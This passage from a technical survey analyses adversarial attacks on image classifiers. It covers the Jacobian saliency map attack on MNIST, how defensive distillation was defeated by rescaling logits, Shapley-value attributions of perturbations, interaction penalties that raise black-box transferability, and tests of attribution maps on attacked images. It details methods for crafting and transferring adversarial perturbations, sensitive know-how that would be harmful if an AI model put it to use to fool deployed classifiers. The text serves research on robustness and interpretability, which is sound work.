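| Another pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

One pixel fails because the rivals' outputs rise slightly in total, and the other because the target's output falls slightly. Together they pass easily, so a score of 0 on the single-pixel map is weak evidence that a pixel is useless. Brightening the pixel with a slope of 5 for the target and a total of 0.1 for the rivals would very likely help the attack, unless that small total includes a large rise in the class that currently leads.

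These numbers must be slopes of logits, because slopes of probabilities would sum to zero in each row. With probabilities, searching for pairs would be pointless, since the best pair would always be the two pixels with the largest target slopes. Consistent with this, Carlini and Wagner found that searching one pixel at a time worked as well as searching pairs when they based the map on probabilities.

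The method adds the two pixels' separate derivatives, with no mixed second derivative in the sum, so a high score for a pair is not evidence that the network combines them. For the function $x_1x_2$ at $(0,0)$, both derivatives are zero and so is their sum, although raising both pixels to full brightness changes the output from 0 to 1. In Papernot's example, one pixel makes up for the other's shortcoming, which requires only addition.

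### A new map after every change

After the program brightens the best pair of pixels, it recomputes the whole Jacobian and makes a new map. Each changed pixel is part of the context for the remaining pixels and may have opened or shut gates that determine their slopes. For $x_1x_2$, the second pixel has a slope of 0 while the first is dark and a slope of 1 once the first is fully bright. The maps therefore account for a pixel's interactions with the pixels changed before it, but not with those changed later.

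The search never undoes a change. Once a pixel reaches full brightness, it leaves the list of candidates and stays bright, even if later changes make it unnecessary. So each pixel in the final set was chosen because it looked best in the image at that step, and the image was different at each step.

The size of the step doesn't match the derivative either. Papernot and colleagues moved each chosen pixel straight to its maximum, because smaller steps increased the number of pixels they had to alter. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, measured the difference on MNIST with a variant of the method. Full steps changed 14.9 pixels on average. Steps of a tenth of the brightness range, with no pixel allowed to move more than half the range, changed 31.5. More frequent updates to the map didn't make up for the smaller change allowed in each pixel. The smaller steps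 left the image closer to the original, though, with an $L_2$ perturbation norm of 1.71 instead of 3.04.

The original map also ignores how much brighter a pixel can get. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, yet it may rank above a dark pixel with a slightly smaller derivative. Another variant from Combey and colleagues multiplies each derivative by its pixel's remaining distance to full brightness. The product is a linear estimate of the effect of raising the pixel to full brightness, much as gradient times input estimates the effect of removing a pixel.

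### The experiment on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the map on LeNet, a small convolutional network for reading digits. They took 30,000 MNIST images and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine other digits, in 270,000 attempts. Each attempt ended when the network gave the target digit or the search had changed about a seventh of the pixels. The search succeeded in 97.10 per cent of the attempts, and the successful ones changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

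The companion map for darkening pixels did less well, succeeding in 64.7 per cent of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggested that darkening pixels leaves the network less information to recognise a digit with. A simpler contributing cause may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, so there are fewer pixels to darken.

These rates are specific to one trained network. When Combey and colleagues ran the original method on a more accurate LeNet, it succeeded in only 87 per cent of attempts. On a slightly less accurate one, it succeeded in 96.7 per cent, close to the 2015 figure.

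In a smaller experiment, Papernot and colleagues counted how many pixel pairs had a positive score in the map of the untouched image. The attack tended to be hard for combinations of original and target digits with few such pairs. They judged this by comparing charts of averages for all 90 combinations, but it suggests that the map of the untouched image alone carries some rough information about the whole attack.

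In the other, they started from a black image for each digit and brightened pixels until the network classified it as that digit. People could clearly recognise the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5, which Papernot and colleagues took as a sign that the map finds the inputs relevant to a class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* repeated this with a stronger attack and produced no recognisable digits. Brightening pixels along the strokes of a 3 is thus only one way to make a network classify an image as a 3.

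### How good the ranking was

Later tests found that other methods could reach the target class by changing far fewer pixels, so the map does not rank pixels perfectly. The table gives averages for successful targeted attacks on MNIST. The 2015 figure comes from Papernot and colleagues, the 2016 figures from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and the 2020 figures from Combey and colleagues.

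| Method | Year | Pixels changed, out of 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Map from logits | 2015 | 32 |
| Map from logits | 2016 | 56 |
| Map from probabilities | 2016 | 45 |
| Elimination of unneeded pixels | 2016 | 16 |
| Map from logits | 2020 | 44.6 |
| Rivals weighted by probability | 2020 | 38.1 |
| Weighted, with remaining distance | 2020 | 35.5 |

The number of pixels needed with the same logit map ranged from 32 to 56 across tests. The tests used different networks and search limits, so only figures from the same year are comparable. The 2015 and 2020 tests stopped searching after about 112 pixels and left the failures out of the average, while the 2016 test had no such limit.

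In the 2020 tests, using the current probabilities reduced the number of changed pixels more than adding the remaining distance did. The order was the same on CIFAR-10, with 46.1, 38.8 and 37.5 changed values. Both corrections use information about the current image that the original map left out, but neither uses any other context.

Comparison with the elimination method shows where the larger loss comes from. Elimination starts with a perturbation that fools the network and may use every pixel. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at the *altered* image, fixes the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value, and looks for a new perturbation without it. When pixels were instead dropped by the size of their change alone, 1.5 times as many altered pixels remained, so the gradient is useful for selecting pixels here too. But elimination scores each pixel as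 part of a working attack and adjusts the others after each removal, whereas Papernot's search scores each pixel before most of the other changes are made and never revises a change once it is made.

On average, then, about a third as many pixels as the map selected would have been enough. They might have been different pixels with different values, so the comparison can't show which of the map's choices were unnecessary. But it does show that the list of changed pixels can't be read as a list of the pixels the attack needed.

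Giving the search more freedom narrows the gap. Wiyatno and Xu let it target any wrong class and either brighten or darken pixels at each step. Combey and colleagues tested this version on traffic signs, where it changed 19.0 values on average, or 15.5 with the competing classes weighted by probability, compared with 13.6 for elimination. It is less clear how much the freedom to choose a class reduces the number of pixels changed on MNIST. In Wiyatno and Xu's results, the original method changed about 18 pixels even when they counted only the easiest target for each image, and the freer version changed 14.9. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), repeats the 14.9 but gives 34.8 for the original method in what it describes as the same comparison.

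These tests date from 2015 to 2020 and use small networks and small images, so they are evidence about the ranking but not about what attacks on current classifiers require. The search over pairs was never used on larger images. On a 299-by-299 colour image, each step would have required comparing tens of billions of pairs.

### A blank map from a saturated softmax

A map based on probabilities can be zero everywhere even when the classifier is easy to fool. In the softmax derivative, the target's probability $P_t$ multiplies the slope of every pixel. If the logits for bird, cat and dog were 400, 200 and 100 instead of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of cat would be about $10^{-87}$. The 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use cannot represent positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores a zero, and every pixel gets a score of zero for the target "cat".

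Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves their order unchanged, so each image keeps its label and exactly the same alterations would fool the classifier. With unlimited precision, the ranking of pixels would also stay the same, since $P_t$ shrinks all their slopes by the same factor. This kind of saturation therefore differs from a flat response to one input or to two redundant ones. Rescaling the logits before differentiating restores the map, without a longer step or another context.

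The effect once made a defence look much stronger than it was. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed dividing a network's logits by a constant, the *temperature*, during training but not during use. The network learns larger logits to compensate for the division. Carlini and Wagner found that training with a temperature of 100 raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482.

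In the original tests on MNIST, the attack based on the map succeeded in 91 per cent of cases at a temperature of 1, 24 per cent at 5 and about 0.5 per cent at 100. Carlini and Wagner learned from the original researchers that they had used probabilities for these tests, not logits as in the earlier experiment. The map therefore lost its information as the defence took effect, so the fall in the success rate did not necessarily mean that the network had become robust.

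Carlini and Wagner scaled the logits back to an ordinary size before computing the derivatives. The attack then succeeded on 96.4 per cent of the images and changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 86 per cent and 45 pixels for the same procedure against an undefended network. They scored each pixel as twice the target's derivative minus the sum of all ten derivatives. That sum is zero for probabilities, so the gradient of the rescaled target probability was enough to score the pixels.

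*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* then varied the temperature from 1 to 100. The success of the map-based attack fell quickly as before, but the average perturbation size needed by a stronger attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

The evidence conflicts on whether the defence also defeats a map based on logits. Carlini and Wagner argued that larger logits exaggerate the influence of irrelevant classes. Scaling alone cannot do this, because multiplying every slope by 100 multiplies every score by 10,000 and changes neither the signs nor the order. Consistent with this, Wiyatno and Xu found that on an MNIST network defended with a temperature of 100, attacks succeeded in 0.1 per cent of cases with the probability map and in all cases with the logit map. But a defended network is not simply a scaled copy of an undefended one, so differences in training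 could explain why attacks with the logit map failed in earlier tests.

### The next change and the finished attack

The current image is the right context for choosing the next pixel because it is the image the attacker will change. Averaging over images with other pixels restored or removed would include situations the attacker does not face. The remaining inaccuracy comes from the size of the step and from how the score combines the classes.

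Explaining a finished attack is a different task, and slopes from any one stage can mislead. Let $m$ be the target's logit minus the highest rival logit, so that the attack succeeds once $m$ is positive, and suppose that two pixels affect it as follows:

$$m = -1 + 0.4\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2 + 0.6\,x_1x_2$$

Both pixels start at 0. The slopes are 0.4 and 0.2, so a search that follows the larger slope brightens $x_1$ first and raises $m$ to −0.6. The slope for $x_2$ has now risen to 0.8, and brightening it takes $m$ to 0.2. The attack has succeeded, and there are several ways to state each pixel's part in it:

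| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in the original image | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gain at the step that changed the pixel | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Loss from restoring only that pixel at the end | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average gain over both orders | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The original slopes add up to 0.6, half of the total rise of 1.2, because they leave out the joint effect. The gains at each step add up to the full 1.2, but they include the whole joint effect in the gain for $x_2$ only because it was changed second. Restoring one pixel at a time counts the joint effect twice, as in the bird game. Averaging each pixel's gain over both orders splits the joint effect equally. This average is the Shapley value, which Wang and colleagues use to divide an attack among its pixels.

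## Dividing an attack among pixels and regions with Shapley values

Wang and colleagues use Shapley values to explain attacks that have already succeeded. They argue that the Shapley value is more objective than the adversarial saliency map because it covers every context, while the map uses only one marginal gradient, which is "biased to a specific context". Their study uses two games. In the first, they divide among image regions the reduction in perturbation size that an attacker gains from being allowed to change those regions. In the second, they divide among the changed pixels the rise in the target's logit relative to the true class's logit.

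### Regions and the size of the perturbation

The players in the first game are the 64 squares of an 8-by-8 grid. For a set of squares $A$, a program searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the target class while changing only pixels in $A$. The norm of that perturbation is $\mathrm{cost}(A)$. An attacker who can't change any pixels can't succeed, so $\mathrm{cost}(\varnothing)$ would be undefined. Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding a border that makes the image a sixth wider and a sixth taller, and always letting the attacker change the border.

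The printed formula has the wrong sign for its purpose. It makes the attributions sum to the cost with all squares minus the cost with none, which is negative if the squares help the attacker. The maps in the paper follow the opposite convention, with helpful squares in red and positive. The formula that matches the maps is

$$\sum_i \phi_i = \mathrm{cost}(\varnothing) - \mathrm{cost}(D)$$

where $D$ is the set of all 64 squares. A positive value then means that access to the square lets the attacker succeed with a smaller perturbation.

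Closing a square makes the attacker search for a new perturbation in all the squares that remain open, whereas hiding the eye in the bird game left the beak unchanged. A square's value therefore depends on how well the others can replace it. Suppose an attack needs a norm of 10 with only the border open, 6 with the border and either of two squares, and 5 with the border and both squares. Each square has a Shapley value of $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$. When everything is open, closing one square raises the required norm by only 1, because the attacker makes more use of the other.

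Letting an attack change more squares can never increase the size of the smallest successful perturbation, so no square should have a negative value. Yet some squares in the published maps are blue (negative), which Wang and colleagues explain as regions that increase the perturbation needed. Estimation error is a more likely explanation. The search minimises a weighted sum of the norm and a penalty for failing to reach the target, and it may stop before finding the best solution. The program also samples only some of the sets.

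A linear classifier makes it easier to see what this game measures. Suppose the target's logit minus the true class's logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $w$, and the attacker has to raise it by $m$. If the limits on pixel values do not get in the way, the smallest perturbations have the norms

$$\mathrm{cost}_2(A) = \frac{m}{\|w_A\|_2}, \qquad \mathrm{cost}_\infty(A) = \frac{m}{\|w_A\|_1}$$

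where $w_A$ contains the weights of the border and the open squares. Take a border and two squares whose weights all have the same norm, and choose $m$ so that the $L_2$ cost with the border alone is 1. Opening the first square lowers the cost from 1 to 0.71, and opening the second lowers it to 0.58. The second square is worth less than the first, although no pixel in this classifier affects any other pixel's contribution to the score. Context dependence in this game is therefore weak evidence that a network combines the pixels.

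In the linear case, the Shapley values also rank the squares in the same order as the size of the gradient inside each square, measured by the $L_2$ norm for the $L_2$ attack and the $L_1$ norm for the $L_\infty$ attack. A single gradient map would give the same ranking with far less computation, since each value of $\mathrm{cost}(A)$ requires a complete attack.

### How similar the regional maps are

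Wang and colleagues computed these maps for three older networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) on photographs of faces, birds, dogs and general objects. For the $L_2$ attack, they used the method from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and for the $L_\infty$ attack, they used an iterative method that follows the sign of the gradient. The two attacks distribute their changes differently. On a photograph of a girl, the $L_\infty$ perturbation covered the whole image almost evenly, but the regional attributions concentrated on her face.

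To compare two maps, they rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1, took the smaller and larger of the two values at each square, and divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Identical maps score 1. Averaged over 10 samples for each of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, the scores were 0.68 to 0.76 for the attributions of the two attacks and 0.47 to 0.67 for the magnitudes of the two perturbations. The attributions overlapped more in all twelve, though the difference was small for AlexNet on faces, where the attributions scored 0.75 and the magnitudes scored 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.15.

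The overlap scores are hard to interpret because unrelated maps do not score 0. Two independent maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.5. If nearly all their values lay between 0.25 and 0.75, they would score about 0.71. The rescaling is also a problem for the $L_\infty$ magnitudes, because it stretches small differences in a nearly uniform map to the full range. A rank correlation would have avoided much of this.

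The finding is still plausible, since the linear case predicts it. In that case, an $L_\infty$ attack changes every pixel by the same amount and an $L_2$ attack changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, but both sets of attributions favour squares with large weights. The linear case also predicts the observation that the attributions for the $L_2$ attack resemble the magnitudes of the perturbation. The maps can therefore be similar without any of the interactions that would make a single gradient misleading.

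### Changed pixels and the gap between two classes

The second game takes one finished perturbation $\delta$ and asks what each changed pixel contributed. For a set of pixels $A$, let $\delta^A$ keep the changes in $A$ and restore every other pixel to its original value. With $y$ for the true class and $t$ for the target, the value of the set is

$$z(A) = S_t(x + \delta^A) - S_y(x + \delta^A)$$

The Shapley values sum to the total rise in this gap. When the gap is positive, the target class has a higher logit than the true class, but the attack can still fail if a third class has a higher logit than both.

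"All contexts" means a narrower range of images here than for an ordinary photograph. When the original image is the baseline, every context is a mixture of two images that usually look the same to a person, so the average covers only images close to the photograph.

In a ReLU network, if no gate switches in any of the mixtures, the gap is linear in the pixel changes, so each pixel's Shapley value is exactly its gradient times its change. If many gates switch, the Shapley values can be far from these products. Finding out which case applies requires measurements on the particular network and attack.

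Wang and colleagues report no such measurement. Their supplement compares three kinds of map, all from their own games: regional values for the $L_2$ attack, regional values for the $L_\infty$ attack, and pixel values for the gap. The three usually agreed, for instance on a dog's head and a horse's body, but differed on a potted plant. The comparison includes no gradient map or adversarial saliency map, so the claim of bias rests on the definitions and the Shapley axioms. One could test it by ranking the pixels changed by the same attack both ways, restoring the highest-ranked pixels first, and comparing how quickly the gap falls.

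### An estimator made of gradients

Computing exact Shapley values for thousands of pixels is impossible, so Wang and colleagues divide each pixel's change into $K$ equal parts and treat the parts as players. They approximate the effect of adding one part by its size times the derivative. For each number of parts $s$, they draw $T$ random sets $A_{s\tau}$ and compute

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{\delta_i}{nKT}\sum_{s=0}^{nK-1}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\big(x + \delta^{A_{s\tau}}\big)$$

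This is the pixel's change multiplied by its average gradient over partly perturbed images. A complete map takes about $nKT$ backward runs.

The choice of $K$ determines which contexts the average covers. With many parts, the estimate approaches integrated gradients, by the earlier argument about splitting pixels. When a fraction $t$ of all the parts is present, each pixel has received a share of its change that varies around $t$ with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{t(1-t)/K}$, which is at most 0.05 for $K = 100$. The estimator still uses more information than a single gradient, since it evaluates the network at many points between the original and the attacked image.

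A small $K$ keeps the contexts in which some pixels have their full change and others have none, but it makes the derivative a poor approximation of the step. For the earlier function $x_1^2x_2$, whose Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, the estimates with $K=1$ are 0 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, which add up to only half the change in output. Wang and colleagues prove that their approximation satisfies completeness, but the proof applies to the exact values of the parts, not to the derivatives that replace them.

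### Two definitions of interaction

The second game also lets one ask which changed pixels work together. For a set of pixels $A$, the formula in Wang and colleagues is

$$I[A] = \phi'_A - \sum_{i \in A}\phi_i$$

Here $\phi'_A$ is the Shapley value of $A$ when its pixels form a single player, and $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of pixel $i$ when every pixel is a separate player. They interpret a positive result as cooperation and a negative one as conflict.

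The formula fails to detect even the simplest cooperation between pixels. Suppose an attack changes three pixels and gains 1 if the first two are both present and 0 otherwise, so the third has no effect. The first two have Shapley values of 0.5 each as separate players and a value of 1 as a single player. Their interaction is therefore $1 - (0.5 + 0.5) = 0$, although neither pixel has any effect without the other. Each pixel's Shapley value already contains half of the joint effect, so subtracting both values removes it.

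A companion study by the same research group, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, defines the interaction between two pixels differently:

$$I_{ij} = \phi'_{\{i,j\}} - \big[\phi_i^{\text{without } j} + \phi_j^{\text{without } i}\big]$$

Each pixel's own value now comes from a game in which the other pixel is always absent. In the example, both values are 0, so the interaction is 1. The table gives the interaction of the first two pixels under each definition for four three-pixel games.

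| What raises the gap by 1 | Set formula as printed | Pairwise formula |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels 1 and 2 together | 0 | 1 |
| Either pixel 1 or pixel 2 | 0 | −1 |
| All three pixels together | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Any one of the three pixels | −1/6 | −1/2 |

The printed formula gives the same value for cooperating pixels and redundant pixels because it uses only Shapley values, which are identical for AND and OR. It is nonzero in the last two rows because pixels 1 and 2 also interact with pixel 3, so merging pixels 1 and 2 into one player changes the split of the total between them and pixel 3.

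The paper's text describes $\phi_i$ as the reward when a pixel contributes independently, which fits the pairwise definition better. But the equation for $\phi_i$ averages over all other pixels, including the rest of the set, and the pseudocode in the supplement also subtracts these ordinary Shapley values. The code used in the experiments may have differed from both.

The pairwise version is the *Shapley interaction index*, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999. It equals the change in one pixel's Shapley value when the other pixel goes from always absent to always present, so it measures context dependence directly. For small changes, it is approximately $\delta_i\delta_j$ times the mixed second derivative of the score.

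### Groups of changed pixels

Wang and colleagues use their set formula to divide a perturbation into *components*, groups of pixels that interact strongly. They first join each block of 4 by 4 pixels into one unit. They then merge the groups of four neighbouring units with the largest absolute interactions, and repeat this with the merged groups until each component contains 64 units.

The program sets the threshold for merging so that 20 per cent of the candidate groups qualify in the first round and 50 per cent in later rounds. It would therefore find components even in a perturbation whose pixels hardly interacted. To get stable results, Wang and colleagues kept the nearest neighbours of each candidate group perturbed in every sample, so the average leaves out all contexts in which those neighbours have their original values.

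They compared ordinary networks with *adversarially trained* ones, which learn from images that a program attacks during training. They used three sizes of ResNet on two datasets: ten species from CUB and the general objects of Pascal VOC. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across the three sizes.

| Share of components | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly in the foreground, birds | 63–69% | 79–85% |
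| Mainly in the foreground, objects | 56–66% | 86–90% |
| Mainly affecting the true class's score, birds | 44–63% | 68–83% |
| Mainly affecting the true class's score, objects | 32–44% | 48–63% |

The differences have the same direction for every network and dataset, which makes them more convincing than any single percentage. Wang and colleagues do not state how many images they used to calculate the percentages. They also cropped the photographs to the object and counted a component as foreground if more than half of its pixels lay in the foreground. In such images, a randomly placed component would often meet this criterion, so the 56 to 69 per cent for ordinary networks may be close to chance.

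If the program used the printed formula, it is also doubtful that these components are groups of cooperating pixels. Many did not correspond to anything a person would name. In the photograph of the girl, for example, one component covered her neck, hair and other areas. The results for adversarially trained networks could still indicate where those networks are vulnerable, but a simpler measure, such as the foreground's share of the perturbation's effect, might show the same thing.

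The lower half of the table depends on a single context. To decide what a component did, Wang and colleagues removed it from the finished attack, leaving all the other components in place, and measured how much the two logits changed. This leave-one-out effect is as tied to one context as the gradient they criticise. They also took the absolute values of the changes, so their rule could count a component among those that mainly reduced the true class's logit even if removing it lowered that logit, which means it had been counteracting the attack.

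### Interactions and attacks on other networks

An attacker often has no access to the *target network*, the one they want to fool. They can instead build a perturbation on a *source network* of their own and hope that it also fools the target, a property called *transferability*. In the companion study, Wang and colleagues propose that perturbations with larger interactions between their pixels transfer less well. They reason that pixels which depend heavily on one another are fitted to the details of the source network, and that a different network may not respond to the same combination.

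The study concerns untargeted attacks, so the value $v(A)$ of a set of changed pixels is the highest wrong logit minus the true one. Computing the interaction for every pair would be impossible, but the average over all pairs has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}] = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\big(v(D) - v(D\setminus\{i\})\big) - \big(v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)\big)\Big]$$

The first bracket is the pixel's effect in the finished attack, and the second is its effect when every other pixel has its original value. These two contexts are enough because, along the diagonal of Owen's extended game, a pixel's slope changes at a rate equal to the sum of its interactions, so adding up the changes gives the slope at the end minus the slope at the start. In the earlier two-pixel attack, brightening $x_1$ adds 1.0 in the finished attack and 0.4 in the original image, and the difference of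 0.6 is the coefficient of $x_1x_2$.

Wang and colleagues built perturbations on two ResNets and two DenseNets, another family of convolutional networks, and transferred them from each family to the other, giving eight pairs of source and target networks. They varied two settings of the attack to produce different perturbations, and stopped each search at the same $L_2$ norm because larger perturbations have larger interactions. In all eight pairs, perturbations with larger average interactions tended to transfer less well.

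Each point in that correlation is one attack setting, averaged over all the images. The correlation therefore shows that settings that produce smaller interactions also produce more transferable perturbations. It does not show whether the same holds among different perturbations of one photograph, and it cannot separate the effect of the interactions from that of anything else that changes with the two settings.

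Their measurements of established attacks are a useful second source. The standard multi-step attack follows the gradient at each new image. The variance-reduced attack averages the gradient over noisy copies, much as SmoothGrad does. The skip gradient attack gives more weight to gradients that pass through a residual network's skip connections.

| Average interaction by source network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 |
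|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-step | 0.422 | 0.926 | 0.909 | 0.784 |
| Variance-reduced | 0.097 | 0.270 | 0.242 | 0.137 |
| Skip gradient | −0.012 | 0.037 | 0.395 | 0.308 |

Both alternatives had smaller interactions than the standard attack on every source network and fooled the target network more often in all 26 combinations of source and target. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-34 to InceptionV3, for example, the standard attack succeeded on 29.4 per cent of images, the variance-reduced attack on 56.8 per cent and the skip gradient attack on 65.3 per cent.

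The relationship is weaker when the two alternatives are compared with each other. The one with the smaller average interaction transferred better in 18 of the 26 combinations, but in only two of the six for ResNet-152, even though the gap in interaction between the two methods was large. Interaction size is therefore a reasonable guide to which attacks transfer, but other properties matter too.

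The success of the variance-reduced attack also suggests that averaging over contexts helps when an attacker needs to fool an unknown network. The gradient at the current image is specific to that image and the source network. Averaging over nearby images smooths out some of the source network's peculiarities.

### Penalising interactions

A more direct test is to reduce the interactions deliberately. Wang and colleagues divided the image into 256 cells and added a penalty to the standard attack. At each step, the program draws a random batch $B$ of 32 cells and maximises

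$$\ell(x+\delta) - \lambda\big[v(D) - v(D\setminus B) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $D$ is now the set of all cells, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The program averages the bracket over 32 such batches.

With one source network and a limit of 16/255 on the change to any colour value, the penalty raised the success rate in all 39 combinations tested, by 7 to 30 percentage points. For example, the rate for attacks transferred from DenseNet-201 to InceptionV4 rose from 37.6 to 63.0 per cent. The penalty also raised success rates against three networks trained to resist transferred attacks, though those rates stayed below 30 per cent. When the source was an ensemble of three networks, the penalty raised the rate for five targets and lowered it for two. One of those two was ResNet-152, which the original attack could already access directly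 because it belonged to the ensemble.

The experiment shows that the penalty improves transfer, but smaller interactions may not be the reason. If the loss is the same logit gap that defines the game, and $\lambda$ is 1 as it was for the ResNets, the two $v(D)$ terms cancel. The program then maximises $v(B) + v(D\setminus B)$, because $v(\varnothing)$ does not depend on the perturbation. It therefore looks for a perturbation that still works after a random eighth of it has been removed, and whose removed part works alone. Training an attack to survive random deletions may help it transfer for the same reason that random resizing and noise do, with small interactions as a side effect.

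This reading also explains why the perturbations they built from the penalty alone, without the classification loss, still transferred moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that such perturbations damage the network's normal inference by reducing its interactions. But the penalty includes a reward for pieces that raise a wrong class's logit, so it is partly an attack.

### The attempt to prove the correlation

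The main later evidence comes from largely the same group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, again report the negative correlation for the two ResNets and two DenseNets, using 50 ImageNet photographs. They acknowledge that the earlier version had not proved the correlation and set out to prove it. They also extend the explanation to twelve methods of improving transfer, which they say all reduce interactions.

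The proof starts from a second-order approximation of the classification loss. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, the sum of all interactions becomes

$$\sum_{a,b} I_{ab} = \delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

An attack of many tiny steps strengthens the parts of the gradient that lie in directions of high curvature. If $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in one such direction and $\gamma_i$ the gradient's component along it, the attack moves the image in that direction by

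$$\frac{e^{\beta\lambda_i} - 1}{\lambda_i}\,\gamma_i$$

where $\beta$ is the total step size. A single large step would move it by $\beta\gamma_i$. With $\beta = 1$ and a curvature of 2, the many small steps go 3.2 times as far as the single one, while at zero curvature the two go equally far. The multi-step attack therefore ends up with a larger $\delta^{\top}H\delta$. Since earlier experiments had found that multi-step attacks transfer less well, Zhang and colleagues inferred a link between interactions and transfer.

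To explain the link, Zhang and colleagues add the assumptions that different networks recognise a given class by partly similar features and that they often disagree about which wrong class comes closest. Suppose the source network confuses cats mainly with dogs. An attack on it will push a cat picture towards "dog", which helps little against a network that confuses cats with horses. If the source network's wrong classes are more evenly matched, the attack mainly weakens "cat", which helps against both networks. They prove that, under their assumptions, more evenly matched wrong classes go with smaller interactions. They give only a plausibility argument for the step from this result to transferability.

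The proof also relies on the assumption that the perturbation does not significantly change which gates are open. With fixed gates, the logits of a ReLU network are a linear function of the pixels, so all the interactions between pixels in the proof come from the softmax and the loss. The 2020 experiments, however, measured interactions in the gap between logits, where fixed gates would leave hardly any. The proof and those experiments therefore concern different sources of interaction.

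The sum $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ also includes the terms with $a = b$, which describe how a single pixel's slope changes with that pixel's own value. This is an effect of step size, not context. The formula for the average over pairs omits these terms, which is one reason the skip gradient attack could have a slightly negative average interaction on ResNet-34, even though Zhang and colleagues prove that the sum in their formula is never negative.

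They also sort interactions by *order*, the number of other regions that are perturbed when one measures the joint effect of two. They report that high-order interactions are larger and transfer less well than low-order ones. That would be direct evidence that context matters within an attack, but the second-order approximation cannot explain the difference, because it makes the joint effect of regions $a$ and $b$ equal to $\delta_a H_{ab}\delta_b$ whatever happens in the rest of the image. Any difference between orders has to come from the higher-order terms or the switching gates that the proof leaves out.

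## What attribution maps show on attacked images

Wang and colleagues had the original photographs when they divided attacks among pixels, but an investigator often has only the altered image and the classifier's wrong answer. A map of that image helps explain the attack only if it highlights the pixels the attacker changed. Maps of correctly classified images can also mislead, because an almost invisible change to a photograph can rearrange its map without changing the predicted class. Researchers have measured how well maps locate a known perturbation and how much they change when the image barely changes.

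### Attacks confined to one region

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the network Inception v3 using 112 of their own photographs, so that none could have been in its training data. A program divided each photograph into regions by colour. The researchers then attacked up to ten regions per photograph, one at a time, always aiming for the class "wolf spider", and obtained 608 images that fooled the network.

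Göpfert and colleagues tested gradient saliency, *guided backpropagation* and *LIME*. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass, which gives sharper maps. LIME hides random combinations of superpixels and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs. They selected between 1 and 20 of LIME's top superpixels, and the same number of top pixels from the two gradient methods. They scored each selection by dividing the number of pixels it shared with the attacked region by the number in either or both.

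LIME had an average rank of 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and saliency 2.58, where 1 is the best of the three and 3 the worst. All three did clearly better than a random choice of pixels. The ranks do not show how large the differences were, and the test put saliency at a disadvantage in two ways. The attacked regions and LIME's superpixels are both connected patches, whereas the largest gradients are usually scattered. Göpfert and colleagues also discarded negative gradients, so a pixel that the attacker had darkened to raise the spider score could be missing from the map.

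A gradient may fail this test for a more basic reason. If every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the saliency map for "wolf spider" is the same before and after the attack, wherever the attacked region lies.

Hiding regions can still reveal the attack. Suppose each region has 10,000 values with weights of 0.01 or −0.01 in no particular pattern, and each value differs from its baseline by about 0.25. The ordinary contributions mostly cancel, so hiding a region typically changes the logit by about 0.25. An attacker who moves every value in one region by 0.02 in the direction that raises the logit adds 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2 to it. Hiding that region therefore has about eight times the usual effect.

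Context plays no part in this example because the inputs to a weighted sum don't interact. Removing a whole region at once may be enough to locate an attack, so LIME's better result is only weak evidence that many contexts are needed.

### Perturbation size as a baseline

*Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, 2022) uses a baseline that ranks segments by the size of the perturbation in them, without using the classifier. This is a stronger comparison than a random choice of pixels, which is easy to beat.

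Their attacks could change the whole input. For each attacked image, they selected the three segments with the highest attributions, copied only the perturbation in those segments onto the clean image, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They call the percentage of images whose class changed the *label-flip rate*. For the gradient methods, a segment's attribution was the average absolute attribution of its pixels.

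The comparison covers LIME, three gradient methods (saliency, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) and smoothed versions of those three. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from 25 noisy copies of each image, while VarGrad takes their variance. The table gives label-flip rates in per cent on ImageNet photographs, with superpixels as segments.

| Network | LIME | Guided backpropagation | Saliency | Saliency with SmoothGrad | Saliency with VarGrad |
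|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5 | 60.2 | 57.8 | 54.3 | 54.8 |
| VGG16 | 55.4 | 49.4 | 40.6 | 43.3 | 44.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7 | 36.2 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
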